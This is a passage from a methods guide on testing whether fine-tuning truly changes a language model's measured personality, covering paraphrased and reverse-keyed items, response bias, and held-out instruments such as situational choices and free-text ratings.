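A researcher needs several rewrites of each item, because any single rewrite may have quirks. *CAPE* (2025) used two paraphrases per item, while Tosato and colleagues used 100. Suppose a model's answers to different rewrites of one item have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The answer to a single rewrite will typically differ from their average by about 0.4 points, and the mean of five rewrites by about 0.18. Five paraphrases and five cue-reduced versions of each item would be a reasonable start. The researcher should analyse the two sets separately because they test different things.

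The rewrites also have to stay out of the training data, which is easy to overlook if the same language model writes both the training dialogues and the rewrites. Published rewrites, including those by Song and colleagues, can leak just as the original items can.

The next step is to remove rewrites that changed the meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions about protecting living beings, used two language models to judge independently whether each rewritten question had the same meaning, kept the constraints of the task, read naturally and differed substantially in wording. The researchers dropped a question if either judge rejected it on any point, which left 262 of 285. They didn't repair rejected questions, and they didn't use the tested models' answers to decide which questions to keep, since that could tempt a researcher to discard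 rewrites that gave inconvenient results.

For personality items, people should also rate whether agreeing with the rewrite indicates the same trait as strongly as agreeing with the original. This works for paraphrases, but a cue-reduced item deliberately says something different from the original, so ratings of meaning are not enough. A better check is to have a group of people answer both versions. The rewritten items should correlate with the rest of the scale about as well as the originals do, and average answers should be similar. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that people's scores remained stable across original and modified questionnaires while models' scores did not. When people's scores are stable across versions, it is more reasonable to attribute a drop in the model's score to the model.

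The researcher then gives both versions to the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same prompt and answer format each time. For each item, the change on the rewrites is subtracted from the change on the original. Here are invented results for the eight extraversion items of the BFI, with reverse-keyed items already converted so that a positive change always means higher extraversion:

| Item | Change on original | Average change on rewrites | Difference |
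|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Reserved | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Full of energy | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Generates enthusiasm | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Quiet | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Assertive | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Shy | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Outgoing | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 1.75 | 1.20 | 0.55 |

The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.36, so the 95% confidence interval for their mean is roughly 0.25 to 0.85. If the rewrites are equivalent to the originals, about 0.55 points of the rise depended on the original wording. The other 1.20 points remained after rewording, so memorised sentences can't explain most of the rise. With cue-reduced items, part of the difference might arise because these items are less sensitive to extraversion in any model.

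The interval should reflect variation between items, not between repeated runs. Asking the same eight questions 250 times could make the interval very narrow, but it would not show whether other extraversion items behave the same way. With so few items, finding no significant difference is also weak evidence that the score survived. An interval from −0.4 to 0.6 for the drop in score would be consistent with no loss, but also with losing a third of the 1.75-point rise.

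## Does the score survive when agreeing counts against the trait?

A paraphrase is usually keyed in the same direction as the original item. Agreeing with "is outgoing, sociable" raises the extraversion score, and so does agreeing with "is friendly and enjoys company". If fine-tuning made a model more inclined to agree with any statement, or to pick the highest number on the scale, its score would stay high on every paraphrase of this kind. Reverse-keyed items can reveal this, because a model that agrees with "Keep in the background" loses points.

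In psychology, a response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, whatever the item says. The best-known kind is acquiescence, which means agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

### Separating the trait from the bias

A simple model of how answers arise comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*:

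answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The midpoint is 3 on a five-point scale. The key is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's level on the same scale. The bias is the number of points by which all their answers shift regardless of content. The noise varies by item and averages out over many items.

On forward-keyed items the two midpoints cancel, so the average answer, F, is trait + bias. On reverse-keyed items the average raw answer, R, is 6 − trait + bias. A higher trait therefore moves the two averages apart, while a higher bias moves them up together. Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

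trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model averages 3.0 on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before fine-tuning, then 4.6 on the forward-keyed items and 4.2 on the reverse-keyed ones afterwards. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, its score would rise from 3.0 to 4.6. But the trait estimate is 3 + (4.6 − 4.2) / 2 = 3.2, and the bias estimate is (4.6 + 4.2) / 2 − 3 = +1.4. The model has become much more inclined to agree and only slightly more extraverted in its answers.

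The same rise on the forward-keyed items can have other explanations, depending on what happens to the rest:

| Change in the answers | F | R | Forward-only score | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Mostly agreement | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| Forward-keyed items only | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | +0.8 |

A model that memorised answers to leaked forward-keyed items and changed in no other way could produce the last row. The formulas still attribute half of the rise to the trait and half to a general bias, although neither changed. They rely on the assumption that a trait moves both kinds of item by the same amount, so it helps to look at F and R as well as the estimates.

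The usual scoring of a balanced inventory already gives the trait estimate, because reverse scoring turns R into 6 − R and the trait formula is the average of F and 6 − R. With an unbalanced inventory, some of the bias stays in the score. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score is trait + (1 − 2p) × bias. Three of the eight BFI extraversion items are reverse-keyed ("reserved", "quiet" and "shy"), so a quarter of the bias remains, and the model in the example would score 3.2 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 3.55.

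A scoring mistake can also hide a large change. If someone forgot to reverse the reverse-keyed answers on a balanced scale, a model with F = 4.6 and R = 1.4 would score exactly 3.0. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a study of models as survey respondents, corrected a similar mistake in an earlier audit, which had not reversed the models' answers to 13 reverse-keyed items before comparing them with people's. The audit's main conclusion held, but the ranking of the models changed.

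### How much of the difference between models is bias?

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 instruction-tuned models, of which 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten were proprietary. They presented each item in a fresh conversation. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same inventory. For each trait, 40 to 60% of the items are reverse-keyed.

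For each trait, the researchers correlated F and R across respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R. It is positive if they differ mainly in bias, because F and R then rise and fall together.

| Trait | Correlation in models | Correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
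| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Under the response model, the covariance of F and R equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so bias accounts for (1 + their correlation) / 2 of the variation. For extraversion in models, that is 1.81 / 2, or about 90%. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people.

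Five of the models gave every item the same number. Leaving them out lowered the correlations only to between +0.55 and +0.74. Bias was slightly smaller in larger open models, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias on extraversion was still about twice that of the median person.

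### Why biased answers look reliable

Researchers often judge a scale by its internal consistency, or how strongly answers to its items correlate. A shared bias can produce these correlations as easily as a shared trait can.

If several models differ only in how strongly they agree with everything, their answers to four forward-keyed items correlate perfectly across every pair of items, so the scale looks ideal. If two of the items are instead reverse-keyed and scored accordingly, the two pairs with the same keying still correlate at +1, but the four mixed pairs correlate at −1, and the average correlation falls to −0.33.

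Real models came close to this pattern. Meyer and colleagues added 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking to the five personality scales. The share of reverse-keyed items in these 29 instruments ranged from zero to about half. The average correlation between items was 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items and near zero on balanced ones. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

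The result held under ten ways of prompting the models, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. The ten prompting methods included reversing the order of the answer options for the whole questionnaire, so reversing the options doesn't remove the need for reverse-keyed items. The result was about as strong in models above the median size of 7.5 billion parameters as in those below it.

Consistent answers on a mostly forward-keyed scale are therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning produced a trait. If training made a model agree more, all its answers on such a scale would rise together, which would look like a large and coherent change in the trait.

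### Default models and fine-tuned models

The study compares default models with one another. It doesn't measure how fine-tuning changes any of them, so it doesn't show that 81 to 90% of a fine-tuned model's score increase is bias.

The percentage depends on how much the models differ in the trait as well as on how biased they are. Suppose that across a group of models, the standard deviation is 0.6 points for the bias and 0.25 for the trait. Bias then accounts for 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.0625), or 85% of the variation. If researchers fine-tuned some of these models to be extraverted and others introverted, the standard deviation of the trait might rise to 1.0. Bias would then account for 0.36 / 1.36, or 26%, although no model had become less biased. These figures are invented, but the trait estimates for the study's default models did cluster near the midpoint, perhaps because their developers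 had all trained them to be similar kinds of assistant.

Some evidence suggests that deliberately varying the respondent makes a difference. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), models answered workplace questionnaires as particular employees, using profiles from a Lithuanian survey. In all 31 models checked, answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they do in people. The questionnaires covered attitudes to work rather than the Big Five, and prompting a model with an employee's profile differs from fine-tuning it. Still, the result shows that a model can answer forward- and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions when it has a person to imitate.

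A constant bias also doesn't affect a comparison of scores before and after training. If a model always answers half a point too high, both of its scores on a forward-keyed scale will be half a point too high, and the difference between them will be correct. The difference will be wrong if fine-tuning changes the bias. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable across similar questionnaires, but they didn't examine whether it stays the same after further training. The bias could easily change if most of the training examples end in "Very Accurate".

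Default models can have a strong response bias and still differ in other ways. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, covering qualities such as emotional tone and concreteness. They separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its reactions to individual words. These reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it suggests a gender. Rating words is very different from describing one's own personality, but the study shows that response bias doesn't explain every stable difference between models.

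### Do language models tend to agree?

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item IPIP questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. They defined agree bias as the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed items, after reverse scoring. A respondent who pays attention to the content should score about zero, while one who always chooses 5 scores 5 − 1 = 4.

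The average agree bias was close to zero in a sample of about one million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's agree bias was higher than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. In the formulas above, agree bias is (trait + bias) − (trait − bias), or twice the bias, so these models' answers were between 0.3 and 0.75 points too high. The model in the worked example, with a bias of +1.4, would have an agree bias of 2.8.

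Later work doesn't support a universal tendency to agree. In the panel of 56 models, some answered too high and others too low, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that acquiescence, or the habit of flattering users, explains the bias. The models answering as Lithuanian employees agreed only slightly more than the people did, by 0.24 human standard deviations on average, with individual models ranging from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

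*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found almost the opposite of the 2023 result. Braun had five models classify legal texts in English, German and Polish, wording the same question in several ways. A neutral version asked whether a contract clause was valid or void, while others asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, changing the neutral question to a yes/no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203%. Four of the five models also answered "no" to the "disagree" version more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models were biased towards the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

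The English results look different under the logic of reverse keying, so the apparent direction of the bias depends on the comparison. "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" are opposite questions, so the shares of "yes" answers should add up to 100% if only the content matters. In Braun's counts they add up to 98% for GPT-4o and between 120% and 130% for the other four models, which suggests that those four lean towards "yes". Misreading "disagree" as "agree" could explain some of this, but it can't explain the figures for Mistral-Small-24B or Llama-3.3-70B, which said "yes" to the "disagree" question more often than either reading would predict.

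Legal questions with a one-word answer are also quite different from personality items with a five-point scale. Because the results vary so much between models and formats, a researcher can't subtract a standard correction for acquiescence from a fine-tuned model's score. The researcher has to measure the bias in that model, using the test's own prompt and scale.

### Misread negation

Many reverse-keyed items contain a negation, and language models sometimes handle negation badly. An extraverted model that reads "Don't talk a lot" as "Talk a lot" will agree with it, and the answer will look like acquiescence.

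Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's extraversion from 3.0 to 4.6, with no response bias. F is then 4.6 and R should be 1.4. But if the model misreads half of the reverse-keyed items, it answers those with 4.6, and R becomes 3.0. The formulas then give a trait of 3.8 and a bias of +0.8, so they capture only half of the real change in the trait.

Comparing the model's scores before and after training doesn't solve this problem. A model at the midpoint of the trait gives the same answer to "Talk a lot" and "Don't talk a lot", so misreading one as the other has no effect before training. The misreading changes the score only once the trait has moved, and will then look like a bias that training introduced.

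Meyer and colleagues checked whether negation could explain their results by recalculating the correlations between F and R using only reverse-keyed items without a negation. The values changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. In an impulsivity questionnaire they used, only one of the 30 items contains an explicit negation, so negation can't be the main reason for its low consistency when the keying is balanced.

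This is good evidence that misread negation doesn't account for the differences between default models. It is weaker evidence about a particular fine-tuned model, because the default models' trait estimates were mostly near the midpoint, where misreading has little effect. Words such as "avoid" and "rarely" can also reverse the meaning of a statement without being obvious negations.

A researcher can run the same check by calculating R separately for reverse-keyed items with and without a negation. The Mini-IPIP6 has one of each for extraversion, "Don't talk a lot" and "Keep in the background". If a fine-tuned model agrees with items like "Don't talk a lot" but disagrees with items like "Keep in the background", it is probably misreading the negation. If it agrees with both, a general bias toward agreeing is more likely. One item of each kind is too few to decide, but the IPIP has enough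 items to make longer lists.

People also have trouble with reverse-keyed items. Some misread them, and Meyer and colleagues found that human answers became somewhat less consistent as the proportion of these items increased. A small drop after adding them is therefore normal.

### Using the test before and after fine-tuning

The most useful thing a fine-tuning study can report is the average raw answer to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, before and after training. The formulas also work on the changes in these averages if the midpoint is left out. If F rises by 1.6 and R rises by 1.2, the trait estimate rises by (1.6 − 1.2) / 2 = 0.2 and the bias by (1.6 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.4.

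Items about other traits can show whether the bias is general. A model that now agrees more with statements of every kind should agree more with both "Worry about things" and "Keep my cool". If it agrees more only with extraversion items, whichever way they are keyed, a general bias is a poor explanation. The model may instead have learned from the training data to answer 5 whenever a statement mentions parties or conversation.

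It also matters whether the model prefers to agree or prefers a high number. These are the same thing if 5 always means "strongly agree". Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items, and say that nobody has yet tested this. Combining it with both kinds of keying would separate three causes, because each one changes the chosen digit in a different pattern:

| Item | Meaning of 5 | Higher trait | More agreement | Preference for high digits |
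|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed | agree | up | up | up |
| Reverse-keyed | agree | down | up | up |
| Forward-keyed | disagree | down | down | up |
| Reverse-keyed | disagree | up | down | up |

The four conditions need comparable items or, better, the same items in several sessions. A model that misreads the scale when its direction changes could produce misleading results, so it is sensible to check first that the model can follow both scales.

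### What reverse keying cannot catch

A model that has memorised the right answer to every item, forward- and reverse-keyed, passes this test. With F = 5 and R = 1, the formulas give a trait score of 5 and a bias of 0, even if the model has learned only which digit follows which sentence.

Lulla and colleagues trained the dark-triad models on a balance of "agree" and "disagree" answers. This was a sensible precaution, because a model trained only to agree could have scored higher on any questionnaire with mostly forward-keyed items. But it also means that balanced keying could not reveal memorisation if someone tested the models on the items they were trained on. The same is true of the questionnaire training in FATE-5.

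One way to look for memorised answers is to reverse the keying of training items while keeping most of their words. A model that learned to answer 5 to "Make friends easily" should answer 1 or 2 to "Have trouble making friends". If it still answers 5, it has probably learned to respond to the words "making friends". To show that the untrained model can understand the changed items, it needs to answer them too, under an instruction to act like an extravert. A model that passes has learned more than a link between a sentence and a digit, but it may still have learned only how an extravert fills in a questionnaire. Passing is not difficult, because many models can work out from an item which answer raises the score.

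Reverse keying also fails to remove the effect of socially desirable answering, which many models show when they recognise a personality test. A model answering this way agrees that it makes friends easily and disagrees that it has little to say. This raises F and lowers R, and the formulas count both changes as trait. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own estimates. The problem is worse for traits with an obviously attractive end, such as agreeableness, than for a trait fine-tuned in an unattractive direction.

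Extreme answering can inflate the trait estimate even when the answers lean the same way as before. Suppose an untrained model leans slightly towards extraversion, with F = 3.4 and R = 2.6, which gives a trait estimate of 3.4. Fine-tuning then makes every answer three times as far from the midpoint. F becomes 4.2 and R becomes 1.8, so the trait estimate rises to 4.2 while the bias stays at 0. Such a shift is realistic, because *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code pushed answers towards the ends of the scale.

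Scores on the other traits can also help show whether the model is just using the scale differently. If the same model started with a neuroticism score of 2.7, tripling the distance from the midpoint would lower it to 2.1, although nobody trained the model to be calmer. If extraversion rises and the scores on every other trait also become more extreme, that suggests a change in how the model uses the scale, an explanation that is less plausible if only extraversion rises.

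The opposite habit, favouring the midpoint over the ends of the scale, can hide a real change. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the models answering as employees did this more than people did. If fine-tuning taught a model to answer this way, its trait estimate would move towards 3 even if its preferences were as strong as before.

The formulas also become less accurate near the ends of the scale, where many fine-tuned models end up. A trait of 4.6 and a bias of +1.4 should give an F of 6.0, but no answer can exceed 5. With F capped at 5.0 and R at 2.8, the formulas estimate 4.1 for the trait and +0.9 for the bias, both too low. If a model answers 5 to nearly every forward-keyed item, its reverse-keyed answers are more informative than either estimate because they can still rise or fall.

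## Does the trait appear on an instrument that training never touched?

A model that has learned how an extravert fills in a questionnaire can pass both the rewording and reverse-keying tests, because in both it still rates statements about itself. A held-out instrument can detect this only if it differs from the training data in more than wording.

### Held-out instruments by distance from training

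Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on answers to half of the BFI's items. Five kinds of held-out instrument are available, and they have less and less in common with that training:

| Held-out instrument | Example | What it still shares with the training |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen items of the same inventory | Rate "is full of energy" | Answer format, style of statement, facets |
| Another inventory | Rate "Love large parties" | Rating scale, statements about oneself |
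| Situational choices | Choose what to do about a walk that has become too sociable | A fixed set of options |
| Probability of trait-tagged replies | Compute the probability of an outgoing reply to a real user's question | Little beyond the definition of the trait |
| Rated free text | Have a judge rate posts that the model wrote | Little, unless the judge works from the training prompts |

The tests near the top of the table are most informative when a model fails them, and those near the bottom when it passes. A model whose score rises on the trained BFI items but not on the untrained ones has probably learned individual answers. If a model's posts on unrelated subjects become more sociable, leaked items are a poor explanation for the change.

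The order depends on what the training set contains. BIG5-CHAT trained its models on short dialogues, so new dialogues are closer to its training data than inventories are.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed using one table of correlations to check both convergent validity (measures of the same trait agree) and discriminant validity (measures of different traits agree less). The table needs at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, because every score reflects the method as well as the trait. For example, two questionnaires can agree just because people who want to look good give flattering answers on both.

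Here is an invented matrix for 50 models that a researcher has fine-tuned to various levels of extraversion and agreeableness, then measured with an inventory and with ratings of free text:

| | Extraversion, inventory | Agreeableness, inventory | Extraversion, text | Agreeableness, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, inventory | (0.92) | | | |
| Agreeableness, inventory | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
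| Extraversion, text | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Agreeableness, text | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | (0.78) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, which describe how consistent each measure is with itself. They should be the highest values in the table, according to Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

Extraversion scores from the inventory and from the text correlate at 0.45, and agreeableness scores at 0.40. These correlations are higher than those between one trait on the inventory and the other in the text (0.30 and 0.25), so the two methods do seem to measure the same traits to some extent. But extraversion and agreeableness correlate at 0.60 on the inventory, so different traits measured by the same method agree more than the same trait measured by different methods. Campbell and Fiske's approach counts this against the inventory. A habit of giving desirable answers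 could produce this pattern.

In a recent article on the method, Marsh counts five guidelines in the 1959 paper. One is that the traits should relate to each other in the same way under every method. This small example can't illustrate that guideline, because checking it takes at least three traits.

A study with a single fine-tuned model can't compute correlations across models, but it can arrange the changes in the same layout. Suppose training for extraversion raises the inventory scores for extraversion and agreeableness by 1.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, and the text ratings by 0.5 and 0.4, respectively. Both methods show a rise in extraversion, but the text's agreeableness rose almost as much, so "friendlier" may describe the change better than "more extraverted".

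Discriminant validity is a problem when testing language models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. They conclude that Big Five scores don't measure an equivalent of human personality in these models.

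That finding concerns differences between models, which may be too small to tell the traits apart. Serapio-García and colleagues instead varied the prompts within each model and found the traits easier to distinguish. In Flan-PaLM 540B, an instruction-tuned Google model, each IPIP-NEO trait correlated more strongly with its BFI counterpart than with any other BFI trait. A fine-tuning study could get either result, depending on how different training makes its models.

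### A second inventory adds little

Scores on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI correlated at 0.90 on average in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and at about zero in the base versions of Llama 2. The high correlations could partly reflect the shared method, because both inventories are questionnaires and Serapio-García and colleagues linked their scores by giving both under the same biographies and instructions. They recognised this danger, which psychologists call common method bias, and added a test on generated text for that reason.

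Some second inventories are hardly separate from the first. The BFI-10 is a ten-item short version of the BFI-44, and the IPIP-NEO-120 is a short version of the IPIP-NEO-300.

A model may be able to infer the answers to one scale from the answers to another, even when the two share no items. Hsu, Chou and Chen tested this in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), using 14 Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 272 people's answers to one psychological scale and had them predict the same people's answers to six others. The correlations between scales in the models' predictions followed the same pattern as in the human data but were stronger.

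Measurement error can't explain the exaggeration. Error weakens correlations, and researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two scales with reliabilities of 0.80 correlate at 0.40 in people, the corrected value is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. The models' correlations were higher than the human ones even after such a correction. But in one comparison the amplification factor ranged from 0.53 to 1.53, so some models apparently understated the relations.

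A model that learns from leaked BFI answers to respond as an extravert may also give matching answers on a sociability or cheerfulness scale it has never seen. In the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, the known answers were in the prompt, and answers learned in training may not spread to other scales as easily. But the dark-triad models' psychopathy scores rose after training on narcissism items, which suggests that trained answers can spread too. A researcher could give such a model six more questionnaires and get six more high scores without learning anything about how it converses.

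Failing on a second questionnaire is more informative than passing. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) selected 5,000 personas (short character descriptions that make a model answer as different people) from a pool of more than 160,000. They used answers to a Big Five inventory from about a million people to match the selection to the personalities of a real population. Then they tested it on that inventory and on three other questionnaires, including one about grit.

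| Average error (lower is better) | Random 5,000 personas | Selected 5,000 personas | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory used for selection | 0.263 | 0.186 | 29% |
| Three held-out questionnaires | 0.239 | 0.226 | 5% |

The selected personas did slightly better on all four error measures for all three held-out questionnaires, but the improvement was much smaller than in the first row. Part of this drop is natural, because the held-out questionnaires measure other qualities, and personas that match people's extraversion need not match their grit. Hu and colleagues also chose among prompts rather than training the model's weights, so the closest parallel in fine-tuning is choosing a checkpoint by its test score.

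### Choices in described situations

TRAIT, the scenario test from *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, uses decisions instead of self-ratings. Its developers had GPT-4 expand the BFI and SD-3 items into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour. For each description, they drew 20 everyday situations at random from a large database of commonsense knowledge, and GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and wrote a detailed scenario for each. The resulting test has 8,000 questions, with 1,000 for each of the Big Five and Dark Triad traits.

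Every question has four options, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. The researchers compute the probability of each option's letter under two orderings of the options, average the two probabilities for each option, and take the option with the highest average as the model's choice. The trait score is the percentage of questions on which the model chose a "high" option. Two psychology professionals labelled the options in 200 questions as high or low, and they agreed with the intended label 97.5% of the time.

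For various traits and models, TRAIT scores differed from scores on two self-report measures, the BFI and a set of yes/no statements written by a language model, which also differed from each other. The paper gives no correlation, so the size of the mismatch is unclear. Refusals may explain some of it, because eight models refused an average of 31% of the BFI's multiple-choice questions and almost none of TRAIT's.

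A single choice also reveals little about a model. The models split three to two across the five extraversion scenarios based on the same description in 53% of cases, and chose the same way in all five in only 14%. They were only slightly more consistent than a model that picked the extraverted option at random 40% of the time, which would split three to two in about 58% of cases and be unanimous in 9%. People also behave differently in different situations, as TRAIT's developers point out, but this inconsistency means that a TRAIT score is useful only as an average over many scenarios.

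The average score can show the effects of training. General instruction tuning of Llama 2 7B, on data not designed to change its personality, lowered its extraversion score by 22.9 points out of 100 and raised its agreeableness score by the same amount. A later round of DPO on the instruction-tuned model changed neither score by more than 2 points.

Like questionnaire scores, TRAIT scores depend on the wording of the instructions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's extraversion score was about 30 under two prompt templates and 44 under a third.

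### Replies to real users' questions

A multiple-choice question still looks like a test. Value Portrait, a dataset by Song and colleagues, is closer to ordinary use. It contains 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, an online forum and an advice column, each with five possible replies. The 681 participants rated how similar replies were to their own thinking and completed the BFI-10 and a values questionnaire. A reply counts as extraverted if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.30 or more with their extraversion scores.

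The researchers compute the log-probability the model assigns to each reply, so the model doesn't have to choose a reply or describe itself. They average these values over the extraverted replies to each query, then over queries, to get the model's generation-probability score for extraversion. They score the other four traits the same way and rank the five within each model.

These rankings had little in common with the questionnaire rankings. Across eight open models, the average rank correlation between the BFI-44 and the BFI-10 was 0.77, but the reply probabilities had an average correlation of only 0.26 with the BFI-44 and 0.11 with the BFI-10. Two questionnaires can therefore agree with each other even when both are poor predictors of what the model is likely to write.

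A ranking of five traits is coarse, so the figures for single models mean little. The correlation between the BFI-44 and the replies ranged from −0.50 in two models to 0.90 in Qwen3-235B, whose BFI-44 ranking correlated with its BFI-10 ranking at only 0.21. If the rankings were random, the average over eight models would have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the observed average of 0.26 is hard to distinguish from no agreement. There is stronger evidence that the two questionnaires agree with each other more than with the replies (p = .016), although the overlap between the BFI-10 and the BFI-44 makes them more likely to agree.

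In people, questionnaire profiles are related to ratings of the replies. Song and colleagues tagged the replies using data from four-fifths of the participants, then tested the rest, who gave higher ratings to replies whose tags matched their own questionnaire profiles. This makes it less likely that the two instruments measure unrelated things.

The comparison of four base models with their instruction-tuned versions also covered these replies. Questionnaire scores for prosocial qualities rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the reply-based scores rose in seven and fell in five. Instruction tuning changed the replies in a similar direction across model pairs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). But within each pair, the cosine similarity between the change in the replies and the change on the PVQ-40 was −0.10. A developer who relied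 on the values questionnaire would have known that training had an effect, but not how it changed the replies.

Fine-tuning studies can use the same method on any model that exposes its token probabilities. They need to allow for changes in style, because a model that has become chattier will make every terse reply less probable, whatever trait the reply expresses. One solution is to compare replies to the same query. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the extraverted reply from −60 to −54 and the average for the other four from −58 to −57. The extraverted reply has gained 5 more than the others' average, and a general change in style doesn't explain that difference.

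### Free text and a judge

The main evidence that inventory scores predict what a model writes comes from Serapio-García and colleagues. They had Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o write social media updates under 2,250 prompts. Each prompt described a person with trait adjectives such as "talkative", at one of nine levels from extremely low to extremely high. The models had also answered the IPIP-NEO under the same prompts. Apply Magic Sauce, a program that estimates personality from text, rated the updates.

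The inventory scores correlated with the ratings of the text at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The researchers conclude that inventory scores accurately capture personality levels that also appear in the models' writing. They ran this test only on the most capable model of each family, so it doesn't show whether smaller models behave the same way.

The prompt probably explains most of the correlation, because it affected both scores. The trait level in the prompt correlated with the text ratings at about 0.77, averaged over traits and models, and with the IPIP-NEO at 0.80 or more in 11 of the 12 models tested. If the prompt were the only link between the two scores, they should correlate at roughly the product of those figures, between 0.62 and 0.77, and the observed 0.67 is within that range. This check is rough because the figures come from slightly different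 sets of prompts and models. Leaked training items might affect only the questionnaire answers, whereas the experiment shows that an instruction to be extraverted also affects the writing.

Studies disagree about whether self-reports predict behaviour partly because they make different comparisons. Song and colleagues ranked the traits of models with no assigned personality, where the differences between traits may be small. Serapio-García and colleagues used prompts to push single traits from one extreme to the other, so there were large changes to detect in both self-reports and behaviour. A questionnaire can be bad at ranking a default model's traits and still detect the effect of a strong instruction. Trait fine-tuning also aims for a large change in one trait, but neither study trained on an inventory, so neither shows how well the score predicts behaviour after leakage.

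### Tests tied to a programme

Education researchers have a similar problem when the developers of a teaching programme write the test used to evaluate it. *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews* (Slavin and Madden, 2009; published as an article in 2011) distinguishes treatment-inherent tests, which cover material that the programme taught and the comparison classes did not, from treatment-independent tests, which cover what both groups had a chance to learn.

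The treatment-inherent tests showed much larger gains in every comparison, according to the abstract in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). Slavin and Madden suggest that reviews of programmes exclude such tests or at least report them separately. *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* covers 645 studies of preschool, reading, mathematics and science programmes, and reports effects about twice as large on experimenters' own tests as on independent ones.

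These results make it plausible that a score on leaked items overstates what fine-tuning achieved, but they don't justify halving a model's score. A pupil who does well on a programme's own fractions test has usually learned some fractions, and may do worse on an independent test just because it covers other topics. A model that has memorised 44 answers may have learned nothing else, in which case its score could be inflated by far more than a factor of two.

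Independent tests also have a weakness, which Gilbert describes as part of a trade-off in a paper forthcoming in *Multivariate Behavioral Research*. A test that researchers write themselves may fit the programme's goals better, but it can also be so closely aligned with the teaching that the large effects it shows don't generalise. A broad test avoids this problem but may miss a real, narrow improvement. It may likewise miss the change in a language model that has become more talkative but not more assertive or adventurous.

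### When the held-out test is at fault

Some faults in a held-out test can raise the score of a model that lacks the trait, and others can hide the trait in a model that has it.

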